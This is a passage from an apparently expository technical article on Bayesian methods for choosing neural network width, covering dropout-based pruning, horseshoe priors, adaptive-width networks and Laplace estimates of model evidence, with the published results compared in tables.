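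Hron and colleagues also noticed that training m and σ separately changes the problem. The penalty then reaches its minimum when m is zero, even if σ is finite. In the original version, which trains m and alpha, the penalty reaches its minimum only as alpha goes to infinity. They suggest that this difference may partly explain why Kingma and colleagues did not report sparse networks. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because Molchanov and colleagues also trained the original version without the cap and still got a sparse network, although training was slower and removed fewer weights.

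### What survives without the Bayesian interpretation

The pruning results do not depend on the Bayesian interpretation, because test error is measured directly after the weights are deleted. Removing all but 1 in 280 weights at the same accuracy is useful either way. The learned alphas also remain a sensible way to rank weights, because they reflect how much noise can be added to each weight before the fit gets worse.

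A proper prior can produce nearly the same penalty. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a 2018 method called Automatic Relevance Determination Variational Dropout, which replaces the log-uniform prior with a Gaussian centered on zero and learns a separate precision for each weight. If we choose the best precision for a given m and σ, the KL divergence becomes

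(1/2) × log(1 + 1/alpha)

This penalty is 0.35 nats at alpha = 1, compared with 0.43 under the log-uniform prior, and 0.02 under both at alpha = 20. In a regression with uncorrelated inputs, the method also removes a weight exactly when its estimate is within one standard error of zero. The objective is now a true lower bound on the log evidence for the chosen precisions, and the penalty for a completely noisy weight is zero because that weight's prior shrinks to zero, rather than by convention. However, the method fits one prior setting per weight to the same data used to train the weights. Molchanov and colleagues had argued against this kind of tuning because it can overfit.

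### Why scattered zeros barely speed up a network

Removing weights one at a time leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrix. A unit can be removed only if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero. If the incoming weights are all zero, the unit outputs a constant, which the next layer's biases can absorb. If a layer kept one weight in 50 at random, a unit with 300 outgoing weights would have only a 0.2% chance of losing all of them. The zeros in trained networks cluster more than this, but the matrix left after removing units is still mostly zeros, and standard software takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

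*Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by comparing a separate alpha for each weight with a new method that puts the noise on whole units or filters.

| Network and method | Test error | Units or filters per layer | CPU speed-up | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, unpruned | 1.54% | 500, 300 | 1× | 1× |
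| Noise on weights | 1.57% | 217, 130 | 1.19× | 1.03× |
| Noise on units | 1.55% | 160, 55 | 2.33× | 1.08× |
| LeNet-5, unpruned | 0.80% | 20, 50, 800, 500 | 1× | 1× |
| Noise on weights | 0.75% | 17, 32, 329, 75 | 1.48× | 1.41× |
| Noise on units | 0.86% | 3, 18, 284, 283 | 5.41× | 1.91× |

Noise on weights narrowed the layers as a side effect. In LeNet-5, it even left the last layer narrower than noise on units did. But it kept 17 of the 20 filters in the first convolutional layer, and because each filter slides over the whole image, the network ran only about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

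### Log-normal noise on units

Neklyudov and colleagues multiplied each unit's output by a random number whose logarithm is Gaussian, with a learned mean and variance. This number is always positive, so unlike Gaussian noise, it cannot reverse the output's sign. They put a log-uniform prior on these multipliers and fitted the weights by maximum likelihood.

With the untruncated prior, the objective would have a useless optimum in which every multiplier has infinite variance and the data have no effect on the model. Neklyudov and colleagues therefore limited the multipliers to the range from e⁻²⁰ to 1, which makes the prior proper and the KL divergence finite. Hron and colleagues' objection then applies to the choice of the lower limit, but this choice seems to matter little in practice, since Neklyudov and colleagues found that it had little influence on the final result. A likely reason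 is that lowering the limit from e⁻²⁰ to e⁻²⁰⁰ adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence for each precisely determined multiplier, which is small beside the log likelihood of tens of thousands of images.

They removed every unit whose multiplier had a mean smaller than its standard deviation, and accuracy did not fall in any of their experiments. Averaging many random passes, as in MC dropout, improved accuracy very little. They inferred that the learned distribution has low variance, so a method that selects units well may not give useful uncertainty estimates.

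On CIFAR-10, three neighboring layers ended with nearly the same widths in two networks that started with different widths. The layers shrank from 512 filters each to 79, 73 and 9 in one network, and from 768 each to 79, 70 and 9 in a network one and a half times as wide. The first layer's final width did depend on its starting width, because both networks kept all of that layer's filters, 64 in the narrower network and 96 in the wider one.

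### Learned keep probabilities

Other methods keep the zeros and ones of ordinary dropout and learn a keep probability for each unit. Srinivas and Babu (2016), in *Generalized Dropout*, put a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, over each unit's keep probability. For each unit, this adds

(1 − a) log p + (1 − b) log(1 − p)

to the training loss, where a and b are the parameters of the Beta distribution. If a and b are equal and very large, every p stays at 0.5, which is ordinary dropout. If both are below 1, the loss is lower near p = 0 and p = 1, so training tends to switch each unit permanently on or off. Srinivas and Babu used this version to choose widths in a convolutional network on MNIST.

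| Ratio b/a | Filters and units left | Test error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 20, 50, 500 | 0.82% | 431,000 |
| 1 | 18, 50, 296 | 0.69% | 263,000 |
| 10 | 11, 33, 38 | 0.84% | 29,800 |
| 100 | 7, 13, 16 | 1.14% | 5,900 |

The last hidden layer ends up with 296, 38 or 16 units, depending on a ratio the designer picks. The formula also goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0 or 1 when a and b are below 1, so no single network is best, and the result of training depends on the starting point.

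Guenter and Sideris (2023), in *Robust Learning of Parsimonious Deep Neural Networks*, designed their prior to avoid this dependence. Each unit has a switch with a learned keep probability p, and the switch's prior has its own probability π of being on. Let C₁ be the average training loss with the unit on and C₀ the loss with it off, both added up over the whole data set. The slope of the objective with respect to p is

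C₁ − C₀ + log [ p(1 − π) / ((1 − p)π) ]

The unit's usefulness is C₀ − C₁, but the log term depends on p and can cause a unit to be kept or removed before it has learned anything. Guenter and Sideris therefore derived a distribution over π, the "flattening hyper-prior", under which the best π always has odds equal to γ times the odds of p, where γ is a number below 1 that the designer sets. The log term is then −log γ for nearly every p. A unit is kept if it reduces the total training loss by more than −log γ, and otherwise its keep probability falls to zero.

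For a fully connected network on MNIST, they set log γ to −25, so each unit had to save at least 25 nats over 60,000 images. They trained networks of three starting sizes, ten times each, and did the same with their own implementation of Srinivas and Babu's method.

| Starting widths | Final widths, Guenter and Sideris | Accuracy | Final widths, Srinivas and Babu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
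| 300, 100 | 49.5, 29.5 | 98.13% | 66.3, 54.1 | 98.20% |
| 150, 50 | 49.5, 30.4 | 98.11% | 44.2, 33.1 | 97.83% |
| 50, 30 | 45.6, 26.8 | 97.98% | 22.0, 17.8 | 96.96% |

With the flattening hyper-prior, the final widths were nearly the same whether the first layer started with 300 units or 150. This is close to what a designer would want from a method for choosing width. Accuracy was slightly below the full network's 98.46%.

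Learning all the keep probabilities together also deals with units that do the same job, which defeat a ranking based on deleting one unit at a time. Suppose either of two units can save 100 nats, but having both saves no more than having one. With a threshold of 25 nats, the expected cost is

100(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 25(p₁ + p₂)

This is 100 with neither unit, 50 with both and 25 with exactly one. Training can therefore delete one and keep the other.

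The method removes units during training, so it also reduces the computation needed for training. On CIFAR-10, it removed 95.6% of the weights of VGG16, a network with more than 15 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 92.92% to 92.66%. Guenter and Sideris estimate that training the full network takes between 3.4 and 4.2 times as much computation as training with the method.

The designer still has to choose γ. A lower γ gives a smaller network, and the right value depends on the amount of data, because a unit's total saving grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. For a convolutional network on the same MNIST images, Guenter and Sideris set log γ to −100 instead of −25. The choice of threshold depends on how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller network, and neither value comes from the evidence.

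*Concurrent Training and Layer Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) later extended the flattening hyper-prior to remove whole layers, and *Complexity-Aware Training of Deep Neural Networks for Optimal Structure Discovery* (2024) used it to remove both units and layers. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) applied the unit-level version to networks that learn by trial and error. It recommended a separate γ for each layer for more flexibility, but warned that these values may be difficult to set in networks with many layers or different types of layers. With a separate γ for each layer, a designer would have to choose as many values as there are widths.

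## Other Bayesian ways to choose width

Methods that learn dropout rates still need the designer to set a threshold. Other Bayesian methods put a prior on the size of each unit's weights, treat the width as an unknown quantity, or compare the estimated evidence for several trained networks. These methods also need thresholds and priors, but they provide information about width that ordinary dropout does not.

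### A horseshoe prior on each unit

With an unscaled prior, a Bayesian network becomes too uncertain as it gets wider, because a small data set barely constrains the extra weights. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrated this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. As the hidden layer grew to 1,000 units, the predictions got worse quickly with Gaussian priors but only slightly with a horseshoe prior.

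Reducing the prior variance as the width grows would also prevent the problem, but it shrinks all units equally. The horseshoe prior shrinks most units strongly and leaves a few almost untouched. For unit k in a layer, it gives each incoming weight the distribution

Gaussian(0, g² u_k²)

where the global scale g applies to the whole layer and the local scale u_k applies only to unit k. Both scales have half-Cauchy priors. A half-Cauchy distribution covers the positive numbers and has a very long tail. If its scale is 1, half of its probability lies below 1, but about 6% lies above 10. For the positive half of a standard Gaussian, the probability of exceeding 10 is about 10⁻²³.

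Suppose g is 0.01 and the local scales have a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. Half the units then have weights with a standard deviation below 0.01. But each unit has a 0.6% chance of a standard deviation above 1, so we would expect about six such units in a layer of 1,000. With a half-Gaussian prior, we would expect none. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez argue that priors with short tails force all the scales to be too small, which harms the predictions. The half-Cauchy prior is also proper, so the model has a valid posterior, unlike a model with the log-uniform prior used to learn Gaussian dropout rates.

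With little data, the units that avoid shrinkage can end up with very large weights. Ghosh and colleagues therefore limited the standard deviation in their 2018 paper. They replaced g²u_k² by

c² g² u_k² / (c² + g² u_k²)

where c² has its own prior with a mean of 6. At c² = 6, a standard deviation of 0.01 stays practically the same, while one of 100 falls to 2.4. This regularized horseshoe consistently improved predictions on the standard regression data sets, mostly on the smaller ones.

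### Fitting the scales and cutting units

Both papers fit the model by variational inference, with Gaussian distributions for the weights and log-normal ones for the scales. A unit's weights depend strongly on its scale, which makes the posterior hard to approximate. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez reduced the problem by writing each weight as g × u_k × β and inferring β, whose standard Gaussian prior does not depend on the scales.

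They tested this by training networks with 15 hidden units on labels generated by a network with two. With the new form of the weights, the horseshoe shrank all but two units to almost nothing, and it did the same when the network had 100 units. The original form did not recover the two-unit structure as well, and Gaussian priors produced no sparsity. All three versions predicted the labels accurately, so you could not have told from accuracy which one had found the right width.

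The 2018 version also models the correlation between each unit's weights and its local scale. In regression experiments with 500 hidden units, it predicted about as well as the factorised version but shrank the surplus units more strongly and more consistently across random starting points.

The shrunken weights never reach exactly zero, so the designer needs a rule for removing units. Ghosh and colleagues remove unit k if

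Pr(g × u_k < δ) > 0.9

under the approximate posterior, usually with δ = 0.001. The product of two log-normal variables is also log-normal, which makes this probability easy to compute. For example, suppose the median of g × u_k is 0.0001. If its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.99 and the unit goes. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability is 0.87 and the unit stays, although its typical scale is the same.

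The result also depends on the prior for g. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez gave g a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, and the 2018 paper reduced the scale to 10⁻⁵. If the local scales have a prior scale of 1, the prior probability that g × u_k is below 0.001 is 0.3% when g's scale is 1 and 98% when it is 10⁻⁵. Unless the data supported a different choice for a unit, the rule would therefore keep it at the larger scale and remove it at the smaller one.

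The 2017 version had mixed results on the ten regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani had used for MC dropout. Its test log likelihood was higher than MC dropout's published score on two, including the naval data (5.52 against 3.80), and equal on one. It was lower on the other seven, including energy (−2.66 against −1.99) and yachts (−2.33 against −1.55). The models were tuned differently in the two papers, so this is only a rough comparison. Most of these networks had only 50 hidden units, and the horseshoe network used all of them on some data sets.

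The benefit was clearer for oversized networks trained on little data. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to predict how two simulated environments respond to an agent's actions, then trained agents on these predictions.

| Environment and hidden layers | Prediction error, Gaussian prior | Prediction error, horseshoe | Agent's reward, Gaussian prior | Agent's reward, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
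| Two-dimensional map, 500 units | 0.187 | 0.058 | 975 | 995 |
| Two-dimensional map, 100 + 100 units | 0.089 | 0.061 | 967 | 993 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), 500 units | 0.924 | 0.558 | −157 | −108 |
| Acrobot, 100 + 100 units | 0.710 | 0.656 | −23 | −18 |

The networks had 346 training examples for the map and 822 for the acrobot. The horseshoe helped in every case, but on the acrobot, switching from one hidden layer to two raised the reward more than the horseshoe did. The horseshoe can reduce the widths in a given design, but the designer still chooses the number of layers, the starting widths, the prior scales and the two cut-offs in the removal rule.

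### A width that changes during training

With a horseshoe prior, the starting width is also the maximum width. Errica, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Width Neural Networks*, removed this limit by letting each layer grow as well as shrink. They number the units in a layer and give unit j the importance

f(j) = e^(−rj) × (1 − e^(−r))

where r is a positive rate that training adjusts. Importance always decreases from one unit to the next, and a smaller r makes it decrease more slowly.

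The width is a quantile of this function, the number of units needed to cover a fraction k of the total importance. Here k is a setting, unrelated to the width K. Errica and colleagues set k to 0.9, which gives a width of about 2.3/r. A rate r of 0.5 gives 5 units, and a rate of 0.01 gives 231.

The network multiplies each unit's output by its importance, so r affects the predictions as well as the width. With k = 0.9, the last unit always has about a tenth of the importance of the first. The multipliers also weaken the signal from layer to layer, so Errica and colleagues start with larger random weights. Without this change, deep networks with rectifier units barely learned.

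Training updates r with the same gradient method it uses for the weights. If r falls from 0.01 to 0.0095, the width rises from 231 to 243, and the program adds 12 units with random weights. If r rises, the program deletes the last units. New units enter with low importance, so they do not disturb the network much.

The width stays constant between jumps, so the gradient measures only whether spreading the importance differently over the existing units would improve the fit, not how much a new unit would help. If giving the later units more importance would improve the fit, r falls, which makes the layer grow.

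The next layer could cancel the importance function by giving larger weights to the later units. Errica and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on large weights and with units whose output cannot exceed a fixed limit. To see how much these measures matter, they reduced the penalty almost to zero and did not use the bounded units.

| Data set | Learned width, standard settings | Learned width, measures removed | Accuracy, standard settings | Accuracy, measures removed |
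|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder spiral (synthetic) | 227 | 539 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pol (tabular data) | 84 | 2,335 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 53 | 4,907 | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Credit card clients | 51 | 53 | 81.8% | 81.8% |

This test capped network width at 5,000, so the MiniBooNE figure might have been higher without the cap. Errica and colleagues found that the weight penalty had the larger effect. The learned width therefore depends on the strength of this penalty as well as the difficulty of the task.

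### Close to penalised likelihood

The formal model behind this method has an infinite sequence of units in each layer, Gaussian priors on the weights and a prior on the rate r. The approximating distribution q gives each weight and each rate a Gaussian with a learned mean. The variance of each Gaussian is fixed at 1, so the method cannot estimate how uncertain any weight or width is.

Errica and colleagues also approximate every average over q to first order, by evaluating the function at the mean of q. Apart from terms that do not affect the gradient, the objective is then the log likelihood plus the log prior density, both evaluated at the learned values, which is very close to penalised likelihood.

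With this approximation, the objective is also no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. In the earlier one-weight example with y = 2 and x = 1, the log evidence is −2.27, but the first-order objective reaches −1.92 at a weight of 1.

Most of the experiments used an uninformative prior on r, so the objective did not directly penalize width. For machine translation, Errica and colleagues left out the prior terms and used ordinary weight decay. But a prior on r can reduce the width. In one test on the harder spiral, they introduced a prior centered on r = 0.05 and gradually strengthened it, and the network shrank from about 800 units to 300 without losing accuracy.

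### Learned widths and accuracy

The next table compares adaptive networks with networks whose widths came from a search on validation data. The widths are totals over the layers the method can change. For the photographs, it could change only the final classifier, because it does not yet cover convolutional filters.

| Task | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, adaptive | Width, fixed | Width, adaptive |
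|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral (synthetic) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 16 | 66 |
| Harder spiral (synthetic) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 32 | 227 |
| MNIST with scrambled pixels | 91.1% | 95.7% | 24 | 806 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 91.4% | 91.4% | no hidden layer | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 66.5% | 63.1% | 256 | 162 |
| REDDIT-B (discussion networks) | 87.0% | 90.2% | 96–320 | 794 |

Errica and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 to one training run that failed to converge. On English–German translation, the adaptive network had a lower test loss (1.163 against 1.232) and a larger total width (8,703 against 6,144). They stress that they aimed to avoid choosing widths by hand, and they do not claim that adaptive networks are generally better.

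The learned widths are usually larger, sometimes much larger, than the ones found by the search. To find out whether the extra width explained the higher accuracy, Errica and colleagues retrained fixed networks at the learned widths. On REDDIT-B, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.7%, so the original networks had probably been too narrow. But on the harder spiral, accuracy fell to 83.2%, with large differences between runs, so the adaptive network's success there must depend partly on how it was trained.

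A further test on REDDIT-B suggests that the exact width hardly matters. Fixed networks with total widths of 250, 500, 793, 1,000 and 1,250 all had validation accuracies between 92.7% and 93.1%. The learned width was within this range of widths, but the network with a width of 250, less than a third of the learned width, did equally well.

The choice of importance function matters more. Averaged over many settings on the harder spiral, the exponential function gave a width of 954 and a validation accuracy of 80%. A power law, which has a longer tail, gave 2,952 and 82%, and a function that stays near 1 and then drops sharply gave 427 and 77%. The widths differed by a factor of seven on the same data, although each function reached 100% accuracy with its best settings. With a given importance function and bounded units, training tended towards similar widths from different starting rates and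 batch sizes.

The ordering of the units also makes the network easy to shrink after training by removing units from the end. Errica and colleagues removed about 30% of the units from a network with 83 hidden units without losing accuracy. Accuracy then declined gradually as they removed more. Removing random units, or those with the smallest outputs before the importance multiplier, worked less well. When they removed units from the front, the network did no better than chance after about 40 were gone.

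A single run of the adaptive method took between 0.4 and 3.9 times as long as a run with fixed widths. The search over fixed widths tried at least five, so the adaptive method took less time overall on every task with reported times. The designer must still choose the importance function, the quantile, the starting rate and the strength of the weight penalty.

### Estimating the evidence from curvature

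Neither method so far gives a score for comparing separate networks. MacKay proposed in 1992 to estimate the evidence for a neural network by Laplace's method, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around its highest point. For a model with P weights, the estimate is

log evidence ≈ log Pr(D | w*) + log prior density at w* + (P/2) log 2π − (1/2) log det H

where w* is the most probable setting of the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the log posterior curves downwards around w* in every direction. A large determinant means a narrow peak, which lowers the estimate.

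The flexible coin model has one parameter, θ, so H is a single number.

| Ten tosses | Log likelihood at the best θ | H | Laplace estimate | Exact log evidence | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | −6.93 | 40 | −7.86 | −7.93 | −6.93 |
| Nine heads | −3.25 | 111 | −4.69 | −4.70 | −6.93 |

The estimates are close to the exact values and rank the two models correctly in both cases.

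Laplace's method also treats surplus weights differently from the dropout objective. Suppose a weight has a standard Gaussian prior and no effect on the fit. Its most probable value is zero, and its curvature is 1, which comes entirely from the prior. The weight's contributions to the last three terms of the formula then cancel, so it adds no penalty, whereas it could add a penalty of 75 nats under the dropout objective.

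The difficulty is the size of H. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has 10¹² entries. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) made the method practical for larger networks by using approximations of H that need only first derivatives of the network, then simplifying these further. One version ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer by two smaller matrices, which have a million entries each in this example. Another version needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal of H, ignoring all interactions between weights.

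Ignoring these interactions can penalise width. In the earlier example, every hidden unit outputs 1 and all widths should have the same score.

| Width | Laplace estimate, full H | Laplace estimate, diagonal of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.02 | −3.02 |
| 10 | −3.02 | −5.28 |
| 50 | −3.02 | −6.38 |
| 100 | −3.02 | −6.58 |

The data constrain only the sum of the outgoing weights. The full matrix captures this, but the diagonal treats each weight as if the data constrained it separately. The error is still tiny compared with dropout's constants.

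A second error favors narrow networks. Swapping hidden units gives a posterior with many copies of the same peak, and Laplace's method measures only one. If the copies are well separated, a layer of width K has K! of them, so the estimate is too low by log K!, which is about 148 nats for 50 units and 364 for 100.

### Ranking architectures

During training, Immer and colleagues repeatedly adjust each layer's prior variance to raise the estimated evidence. After training, they compare the final estimates for different architectures. The method needs no validation data, and it takes about twice as long as an ordinary training run when they estimate the evidence every ten passes through the data.

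In a small regression problem, a network with one hidden layer and 151 parameters could not follow the curve, and it had lower estimated evidence than a network with three hidden layers and 5,221 parameters. So the method does not simply favor fewer parameters.

In a larger test, they trained about 40 networks on each of three image data sets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were plain convolutional networks and residual networks, which add connections that skip over layers. Their relative widths ranged from 2 to 64 and their depths from 1 to 110. On both data sets, the ranking by estimated evidence had a 97% correlation with the ranking by test accuracy. Wider residual networks had higher evidence and accuracy, while depth showed no clear trend.

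On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the correlation was only 69%. Immer and colleagues suggest that the evidence often favored a much smaller network over a slightly more accurate one. That preference may be reasonable, but a designer who wants the highest accuracy would choose the more accurate network.

The method was also competitive for setting the priors, and it matched or beat networks tuned by cross-validation on six of eight regression data sets. It failed badly on the yacht data, the smallest set, where the version with the most complete H had a test log likelihood of −5.89, compared with −1.01 for the best cross-validated method. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) later used the same kind of estimate to learn which changes to an input should not affect the prediction.

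The designer still has to propose the candidate architectures, train each one and choose an approximation of H. The approximation affects the scores considerably. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the estimated log evidence per training example was −0.717 with the layer-by-layer approximation and −0.876 with a diagonal one. Over 50,000 images, the difference is about 8,000 nats. Part of it may come from differences in training, since each network's priors were set using its own approximation. Even so, scores from different approximations are not comparable.

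### Whether higher evidence means better predictions

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argued against simply picking the network with the highest evidence, even though the correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are strong. Their main objection is that the evidence also depends on the predictions a model makes before it has learned much from the data.

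They gave an example with 100 noisy observations of a function made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies. One model had all nine frequencies, and the other had only three, so it could not represent the function. The log evidence was 28.9 for the correct model and 53.8 for the simpler one, odds of more than 10¹⁰ to one in favor of the simpler model. With more than about 50 observations, the correct model made better predictions, but the evidence favored the simpler one until there were 297 observations.

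The cause was the prior, which gave every wave in both models a typical size of 1. In the true function, the typical size fell with frequency, to 1/81 for the ninth wave. The correct model therefore predicted very poorly at first, which lowered its evidence. With a prior that matched the true sizes, the nine-frequency model predicted well from the start.

Lotfi and colleagues then repeated the architecture comparison with 25 convolutional and residual networks. They fixed the prior precision (one divided by the prior variance) and measured how well the estimated evidence ranked the networks by test accuracy. The correlation was positive at a precision of 100 but became increasingly negative as the precision fell to 0.1 and 0.001, although the accuracies hardly changed.

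The Laplace formula explains why. A weight with prior precision l² lowers the estimate by

(1/2) log(1 + curvature from the data / l²)

apart from the weight-decay term. If the curvature from the data is 1,000, this is 1.2 nats at a precision of 100 and 6.9 nats at 0.001. For a network with a million such weights, the weaker prior lowers the estimate by an extra 5.7 million nats. A wide network has more weights and so loses more, even if the weaker prior barely changes its predictions.

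This result does not directly contradict the one by Immer and colleagues, who learned a separate prior precision for each layer. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the correlation became positive again. When they learned one precision for the whole network, it was still negative among the plain convolutional networks. They object that there is no general rule for how many prior settings to learn. Learning too many is also risky, because a flexible enough prior can fit the training data so closely that the evidence no longer protects against overfitting.

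Their own proposal is to leave out the early predictions. The conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later observations given the earlier ones:

Pr(y_m, …, y_N | y_1, …, y_(m−1))

In the coin problem, suppose the first eight tosses include four heads and the last two are one head and one tail. The evidence for all ten tosses favors the fair coin by a factor of 2.7. Given the first eight tosses, the fair coin assigns the last two a probability of 0.25 and the flexible model assigns them 0.227. The last two tosses therefore favor the fair coin by a factor of only 1.1.

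This score correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precisions. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and the score penalizes confident mistakes. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation. The designer has to choose the cut-off m. The method is close to ordinary validation, except mainly that it scores the held-out observations jointly instead of one at a time.

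Lotfi and colleagues still recommend the evidence for comparing hypotheses fixed before the data arrive, and for finding constraints. For example, if data lie near a flat surface in a larger space, maximizing the likelihood always gives the largest possible number of dimensions, whereas maximizing the evidence gives the right number as the data grow. Arbel and colleagues, who reviewed the debate in 2023, still consider the evidence a reasonable criterion for choosing models. That seems right for networks whose priors have been fitted layer by layer. With an arbitrary fixed prior, held-out data are a safer guide to width.

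Each of these methods provides something that dropout lacks. The horseshoe prior gives each unit a learned scale, which can identify the units to remove. Adaptive Width Neural Networks order the units in a layer so that one learned rate can set the layer's width. Laplace's method provides a score for comparing networks of different widths, as long as the designer uses the same approximation of H for each network and fits their priors with equal care.
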